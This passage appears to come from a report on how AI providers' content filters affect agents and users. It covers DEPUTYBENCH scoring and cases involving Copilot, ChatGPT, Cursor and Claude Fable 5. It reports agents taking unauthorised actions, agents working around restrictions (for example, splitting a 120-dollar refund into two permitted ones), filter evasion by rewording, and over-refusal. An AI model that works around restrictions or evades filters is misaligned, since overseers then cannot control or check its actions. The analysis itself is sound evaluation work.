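In these experiments, the researchers controlled the filters and could make them return feedback. A model provider's filter may just end the request with one of the refusal signals described earlier, and anyone testing the agent then has to decide how to score the run.

Zhao and Lin (2026) faced this problem in *DEPUTYBENCH*, which tested 12 models as office agents. Each suspicious task has a legitimate twin with the same business goal. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. In the suspicious version, the lower limit already applies, so the agent should decline. In the legitimate version, it takes effect later, so the agent should approve.

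Zhao and Lin report three scores. Safety is the share of suspicious runs without a harmful action, and completion is the share of legitimate runs that the agent finished without harm. Paired success requires both:

$$\text{paired success} = \frac{\text{pairs that are safe in one version and complete in the other}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

When a provider blocks a run, a suspicious run counts as safe unless the agent has already done harm, and a legitimate run counts as incomplete. The scores therefore combine the model's behaviour with the filter's, as in the earlier example with Fable 5.

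As an invented example, suppose a model would behave correctly in 90% of both kinds of task, but the provider's filter blocks both versions of 10 pairs out of 100, regardless of what the model would have done. If the model still gets 90% of the rest right, its safety score is $10 + 0.9 \times 90 = 91\%$ and its completion score is $0.9 \times 90 = 81\%$. The model looks overcautious, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

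The problem is worst when the filter acts before the first tool call, because the run then counts towards safety without showing whether the agent would have checked the spending limit. A filter that blocked everything would score 100% for safety and 0% for both completion and paired success, so paired success is the best of the three measures for detecting excessive blocking.

A safety score alone can mislead because it doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks a model completes. In the published results, GPT 6 Astra tied for the highest safety score, 99.1%, but completed 84.2% of the legitimate tasks. Gemini 4 scored 98.2% for safety and completed 94.2%. Its paired success was 92.6%, compared with 83.3% for GPT 6 Astra. These scores alone don't distinguish work lost because of the models from work lost because of their providers' filters.

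Another of Zhao and Lin's experiments suggests that blocking an agent's look-ups can be hazardous. They removed the records that would show whether an action was allowed, but left the agent able to perform it. Six models performed the action in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly showed that they had no permission. A filter that stops an agent from reading a policy, but not from making a payment, could create the same situation. The evidence is limited because the experiment didn't involve a filter, and 61 of the 100 unauthorised actions came from four privacy tasks. Without those four tasks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

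### Giving up and working around

Sankar and colleagues measured retrying directly. They counted a recovery only when the agent met the missing requirement and then succeeded with the same action, which makes recovery a strict measure of replanning. Sun and colleagues counted how often a filter's request for a new plan led to a verdict. Naik and colleagues measured only whether the whole scenario ended better, which doesn't show what the agent changed.

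It is harder to tell when an agent chose to give up. Sun and colleagues recorded how often agents refused, but their filter instructs the agent to refuse when the filter classifies a task as entirely harmful, so refusing isn't always the agent's choice. The agent also didn't choose to end the two desktop tasks that stopped at the retry limit. In Zhao and Lin's results, a task could be unfinished because the agent decided to stop, made a mistake or was blocked by a provider.

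None of the six studies includes a rate of workarounds among its main results. The closest evidence is the invented business needs in Anand and colleagues' tests, but those are examples from a few runs of one task. Workarounds also happen outside such benchmarks. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

LeanGuard's record of zero forbidden calls doesn't show how common such workarounds are, because it counts only calls that break a written rule, and a successful workaround may use only permitted calls. Researchers would have to check the result as well, as Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did when they inspected the files and settings the agent left behind. In the shop's case, the log would list two permitted refunds of 60 dollars each, and only the customer's account would show that the assistant had paid out 120 dollars without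 approval.

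## Reports of filters that disrupted ordinary work

Outside experiments, evidence that filters disrupt people's work usually comes from forum complaints, news stories or blog posts, sometimes with a reply from the company. These reports include failures that few researchers would think to test for, such as a programming assistant that stops when it encounters the word "gender". The five cases here date from 2021 to 2026. In the most recent, Anthropic apologised for a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that made some answers worse without notifying the user.

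### GitHub Copilot and a list of 1,170 words

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), found a coded list of forbidden words in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a developer types. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list stops Copilot from responding to input or producing output that contains any of its 1,170 words. It includes offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

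GitHub stored the list as hashes, which are codes that are hard to turn back into the original words. The software can hash each word it processes and check whether the code is on the list. A developer who opens the list sees only codes, and to identify a word has to guess it, hash the guess and look for a match.

Programmers ran into the filter with ordinary vocabulary. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's own forum, a developer complains that Copilot stops on code containing "gender" or "sex". Another works in the fashion industry, where age and gender are a basic part of the data. A clothing shop's software might describe a product like this:

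```python
class Product:
    size: str
    colour: str
    gender: str
```

A filter that matches single words can't distinguish this harmless use from a harmful one. The developer who started the discussion said Copilot shut down on most of the files that mentioned gender, and called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented.

One reply suggested putting `x_` in front of "gender". Every programmer who later worked on the product would then have to put up with a field called `x_gender`. Someone who wanted offensive output could use the same trick, so the filter inconveniences honest users while doing little to stop anyone else.

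Another commenter wrote that the problem remained and seemed unlikely to go away soon. The developer blamed a list of banned words, but the discussion doesn't prove that "gender" and "sex" were on the list Dolan-Gavitt found. Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment. If so, GitHub had little reason to make exceptions for harmless uses, because missing suggestions rarely get news coverage.

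### Names that ended ChatGPT conversations

Over a weekend at the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. When it tried, the chat ended with the message "I'm unable to produce a response". The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the name worked again by Tuesday, but five other names still ended the chat: Brian Hood, David Faber, Guido Scorza, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's questions about the cause.

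The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only OpenAI's consumer apps. Developers who used the models through OpenAI's API had no trouble with the names, so the cause was probably a check in or around the app rather than something the models had learned in training.

Many of the people on the list had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, settled with OpenAI out of court after ChatGPT made up lurid stories about him. Turley, a law professor, had accused ChatGPT of inventing a sexual harassment scandal but said he had filed no lawsuit. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI blocked the names to prevent more false stories. This explanation is weaker for David Mayer, as users could only speculate that his name was blocked because of a request under European data protection law.

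The Independent also put the question to ChatGPT, which suggested privacy concerns, biased data and a problem with its filters. That answer is very weak evidence, because a model normally has no information about a filter that runs outside it.

Blocking a name also blocks harmless sentences that contain it, including those about other people with the same name. If an employee of the shop in the earlier examples had asked ChatGPT to sort a list of 200 customers, and one was called David Faber, the answer would have stopped at his row. A web page that mentioned one of the blocked names could presumably have interrupted a summary of the page in the same way, whether or not its owner intended that.

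A classifier that considered the whole sentence could have allowed a list of Zittrain's publications and blocked a made-up claim that he committed a crime. But it would have taken longer to build and would have missed some false claims. A filter that matches the exact name catches it almost every time, which matters to a company facing a legal complaint. It is also quick to undo; the fix for the name David Mayer took days.

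### A licence file that Claude could not finish

Programmers normally license open-source software by copying the text of a standard licence word for word into a file. Early in 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, found that Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly failed to do this.

A user's complaint, *How to turn this off?*, describes agents that halted in several unrelated projects with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". The error gave no further reason and included an instruction for the software not to retry. After several blocks, the user noticed that each had occurred while the agent was writing something that it would make more sense to copy. The attached example was a licence file of about 11 kilobytes.

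Cursor's staff first said the block came from one of Claude's safety filters, which they couldn't turn off, and suggested using another model. The user suspected that Cursor had caused it. A staff member later confirmed that the error came from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that such blocks generally arise from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, and that they don't reflect a judgement about the content. The filter had little to do with safety in the usual sense. Anthropic accepts that the blocks can affect people who didn't intend to copy anything, and warns that it may suspend the accounts of people who repeatedly try to extract copyrighted text.

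This policy makes sense for a novel but not for a standard licence, which its publishers want people to reproduce exactly. A standard licence also appears in a huge number of public projects, so a filter that compares outputs with known text would be especially likely to recognise it. A short list of exempt licences would solve most of the problem.

The user also suggested detecting the error automatically and telling the agent to reword the text and try again. This might well get past the filter, since Ippolito and colleagues found that small changes in wording defeat a check for exact copying. But a reworded licence may have a different legal meaning. The agent would appear to have recovered from the block, but the project would have a licence that no lawyer had written. It would be safer for the agent to run a command that copies the official file, so the model doesn't have to write the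 text.

### Ordinary settings replaced with [REDACTED]

Cursor also offers cloud agents, which work on a copy of the user's code on Cursor's servers. Users can give them environment variables, which are named settings, such as a password or the location of a data centre, that a program reads while it runs. Users can mark a variable as "Redacted" to hide its value from the model.

In April 2026 a user reported that these agents had begun to edit lines unrelated to their task. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, the user explains that the agents replaced any value that matched one of the settings. For example, the line

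```python
region = "us-east-1"
```

would become

```python
region = "[REDACTED]"
```

The user first suspected a scanner on GitHub, but that scanner was turned off. The next theory was that Cursor scanned every edited file for secrets before saving it, and the user asked for Cursor to scan only the changed lines.

A member of Cursor's staff gave a different explanation, saying that Cursor removed the value from everything the model could read, including files and tool results. The line already contained [REDACTED] when the model opened the file, and the model might write the placeholder back when it saved its edits. Scanning only the changed lines would not have helped, because the damage began when the model read the file.

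This is how {EMAIL} could overwrite Dana's address in the earlier example. SlotGuard prevents this by restoring the original values. Cursor's software had the original values here but evidently didn't restore them.

The filter also matched a value's characters wherever they occurred, regardless of what they meant there, so the risk was greatest for settings with common values. If somebody had redacted a setting whose value was "production", the model would have lost that word throughout the code.

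Cursor's staff advised the user to redact only real secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Other settings would stay encrypted and still reach the program, but Cursor would no longer search for their values. The user agreed that this setting hadn't needed redacting. A real secret in the code could still be overwritten, but Cursor later announced in the same thread that the bug should now be fixed.

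The damage was easy to spot because programmers usually review a list of changed lines before they accept an agent's work, and [REDACTED] stands out there. A reviewer could easily have missed a format-preserving substitute, such as the name of a different region.

### Why complaints say little about frequency

None of these four cases includes a count of how many people had the same problem. The user with the licence file was certain that the filter was ruining the day for many others, while Cursor's staff knew of no other user who had hit it unexpectedly.

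The number of complaints is also a poor guide to a filter's error rate. A popular service that checks 10 million outputs a day and wrongly blocks one in 100,000 would make 100 wrongful blocks a day. If one in 100 of those led to a forum post, a new complaint would appear every day. A specialised tool with 200 users might wrongly block ten of them, or 5%, without any of them posting about it. The first filter would have the worse reputation despite a far lower error rate.

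People also report only what they notice. The licence error came with a message that users could search for, whereas a developer whose suggestions stop may blame the internet connection. Programmers are probably also over-represented, because they already report bugs on public forums.

Users can be wrong about what caused a disruption, as the two Cursor threads show. Their complaints also don't show what a filter prevented. For example, the filter that ended ChatGPT conversations when certain names came up may have prevented many false accusations or none.

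A single report can still prove that a failure is possible, especially if others can reproduce the failure. The [REDACTED] report explained how to do so by creating a setting with a common value and then asking an agent to edit a file containing that value. These steps were more useful to Cursor's engineers than an error rate would have been.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Claude Fable 5 is the best documented of the five cases, because Anthropic published an account and outside testers measured how often the filters intervened. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, users received a notice whenever a filter for cybersecurity, biology or distillation passed their request to Opus 4.8. For a fourth area, developing frontier AI models, Anthropic chose a method that users would not see.

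The system card originally explained that Fable would not fall back to another model for these requests. It would keep answering, but with limited effectiveness. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day, including its examples of affected work, such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. It named three possible techniques:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding instructions the user didn't write.
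- Steering vectors change the model's activations while it works. In the usual form, the operator replaces the activations $x$ in one layer with $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the operator can switch on for particular requests.

This most resembles a format-preserving substitute, because the user gets something that looks like a normal answer. It doesn't block the answer, and unlike sanitising, it doesn't remove anything from a finished one.

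Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company expected little other effect on the model's behaviour, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic restricted this work because it feared speeding up AI development as a whole, especially at companies with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but they would not stop the companies most willing to break them.

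It is hard to weaken one ability without disrupting others. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the measure caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The released version did not increase that distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

### The objections and Anthropic's reversal

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even if they frustrated users. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected to the hidden measure because it misled the people who relied on the model. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade the affected requests openly. He also suspected the measure had more to do with protecting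 Anthropic's lead than with safety.

Critics worried that academics could no longer test the model properly or use it for AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions a more practical worry, that researchers had paid for a model that didn't do what they expected. Engadget also incorrectly reported that Anthropic had not documented the restriction. The system card disclosed the policy on page 13 of 319, but users would not have known when it affected them.

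Anthropic gave in late on June 10, the day after the launch. In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which had allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

From that week, Fable's apps passed flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 and told the user each time. Developers using the API received a refusal with a reason. Anthropic also rewrote the system card, so the original passage is now found mainly in other people's quotations.

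The change satisfied some critics more than others. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate, even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive. He thought the secrecy was a serious mistake, but one that the company had fixed within 48 hours. Lambert welcomed the quick response but thought it had not fully restored trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

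### Hidden and visible intervention compared

Anthropic's argument for hiding the measure is somewhat persuasive. If a filter shows a notice for every block, an attacker can reword the request until one version gets through. Without the notice, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be. This takes longer, so a hidden filter can provide some protection even if it would be easy to evade when visible. The developer can then use a filter that covers fewer topics and interrupts fewer innocent people.

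The argument is weaker for this safeguard. A rival AI company can test whether a model's code works, for instance by timing it or running a small training experiment, and can compare it with another model's code for the same task. Such a company also already knew from the system card which topics to check. Students and small research groups have less money for comparisons, so they were the least likely to detect a bad answer, even though it would harm them most.

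Hiding an intervention also removes user complaints, the usual way of finding mistakes. Users complained about Fable's biology filter because they could see it, and Anthropic retrained it within two months. Users can't report a hidden false positive because it looks to them like an ordinary bad answer. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives may be true, but users had no way to check it.

People whose requests were never flagged also have this doubt. When a researcher's training code fails, the researcher or Fable might have made a mistake, or the safeguard might have interfered. The safeguard affects only 0.03% of traffic, but this reassures a typical user much more than someone who works on AI training all day. Testers running a benchmark of AI research skills would also be unable to separate the model's ability from the effect of the safeguard.

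When a filter visibly blocks an output, an agent can at least replan, ask a person or stop. If the filter instead returns subtly worse code, the agent may build on that code for hours.

Keeping a filter's detection methods secret is easier to defend than secretly changing the model's answers. If a developer keeps its classifier's rules private, or records suspicious requests without changing the answers, users can still rely on what the model writes. On this evidence, Anthropic was right to abandon hidden changes to answers.

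Whether a user can see a filter at work is partly a matter of degree, as the five cases show.

| Case | What the user could see | Explanation available to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Suggestions stopped | None, because the list was in code |
| ChatGPT names | An error message | None from OpenAI |
| Licence text | An error message | A general help page |
| Cursor's cloud agents | [REDACTED] in the changed lines | A reply from staff |
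| Fable 5, AI development, at launch | Nothing unusual | A general passage in the system card |
| Fable 5, AI development, after the change | A notice, or a refusal from the API | The category of the refusal |

Users can miss even the visible version in some settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that testers had to search the logs to find which model had done a task. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, one flag in Cowork, the company's app for office work, moves the whole chat to Opus, and the user has to start a new chat to return to Fable. A user who misses the notice could therefore mistake a long stretch of Opus's work for Fable's.

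### How often Fable's filters intervened at launch

Anthropic admitted at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. In one early example, Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" on June 10 and triggered a downgrade. The same question soon got a normal answer.

The rate of intervention depended heavily on the kind of work.

| What the testers counted | Share affected |
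|---|---|
| Sessions in Anthropic's early data | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks | 20.9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions put by Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

These figures are consistent. Most chat users don't ask about biology or security, while tests of difficult work include a lot of both. Long agent tasks also involve many more checks.

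An average score can hide a filter's effect on specialists. Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored Fable with and without the fallback to Opus. When it counted every refusal as a failure, Fable's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

That drop of about 38 percentage points means Fable's filters must have stopped at least that share of the questions, apart from any random differences between test runs. The score can fall only on questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. These are published multiple-choice questions, so hardly any of them can have been dangerous.

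Fallbacks kept most of the score on such tests, but they cost more on work where the stronger model has an advantage. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5, which has the same weights without Fable's extra filters, scored 88.0%. Fable scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The filters intervened in about a fifth of Fable's attempts, yet they removed about 70% of its lead over Opus:

$$\frac{88.0 - 84.3}{88.0 - 82.7} = \frac{3.7}{5.3} \approx 0.70 .$$

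One explanation is that the filters tended to catch the harder tasks, where Fable would have been most useful. The estimate is rough because the test has only 89 tasks with five attempts at each, so gaps of a few points can arise by chance.

In ProgramBench, another of Anthropic's coding tests, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version. Anthropic published no separate result for Fable because its cybersecurity filters block this kind of task entirely. The test is harmless, but it resembles the analysis of compiled programs that the filters are meant to stop.

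### Fewer blocks since August

Complaints continued through the summer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task and a running joke that Fable wouldn't explain how babies are made. Anthropic has since announced three reductions.

| Change | Reported reduction | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| New biology filter, August | About 85% | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
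| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% | All blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The August change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Anthropic deliberately left a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The improvement would be large for a student but might be barely noticeable to a virologist.

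Part of the reduction in the September figure came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 was the first version allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, so requests to do this, which the classifier had correctly blocked under the old rules, no longer count as blocks. That part of the reduction doesn't mean that the classifier became more accurate.

Customers had been pressing for these changes. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

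The 55% for Fable 5.2 combines the falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology mentioned earlier. If those were the only two categories in the count, and $c$ was cybersecurity's share of the blocks in Fable 5.1, then

$$0.60\,c + 0.40\,(1-c) = 0.55,$$

which gives $c = 0.75$. About three-quarters of the earlier blocks would have been in cybersecurity. The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be somewhat different, but the overall figure mainly reflects the experience of people who write or secure software.

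Two successive falls of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity interventions, and successive falls of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of the original biology fallbacks. These figures are only rough indications, because the percentages come from different products and different kinds of request. People may also have changed what they ask, and any biologist who gave up on Fable in June would no longer add to the count of blocks.

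All three reductions come from Anthropic's own data, and none of them is the probability that a particular request will go through. Le Goff makes this point in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* with the example of a request for a plan to make an application more secure. An independent evaluation found that Fable 5.2 still passed this defensive task to Opus 4.8. A security team that writes such plans every week could trigger the filter far more often than the average user.
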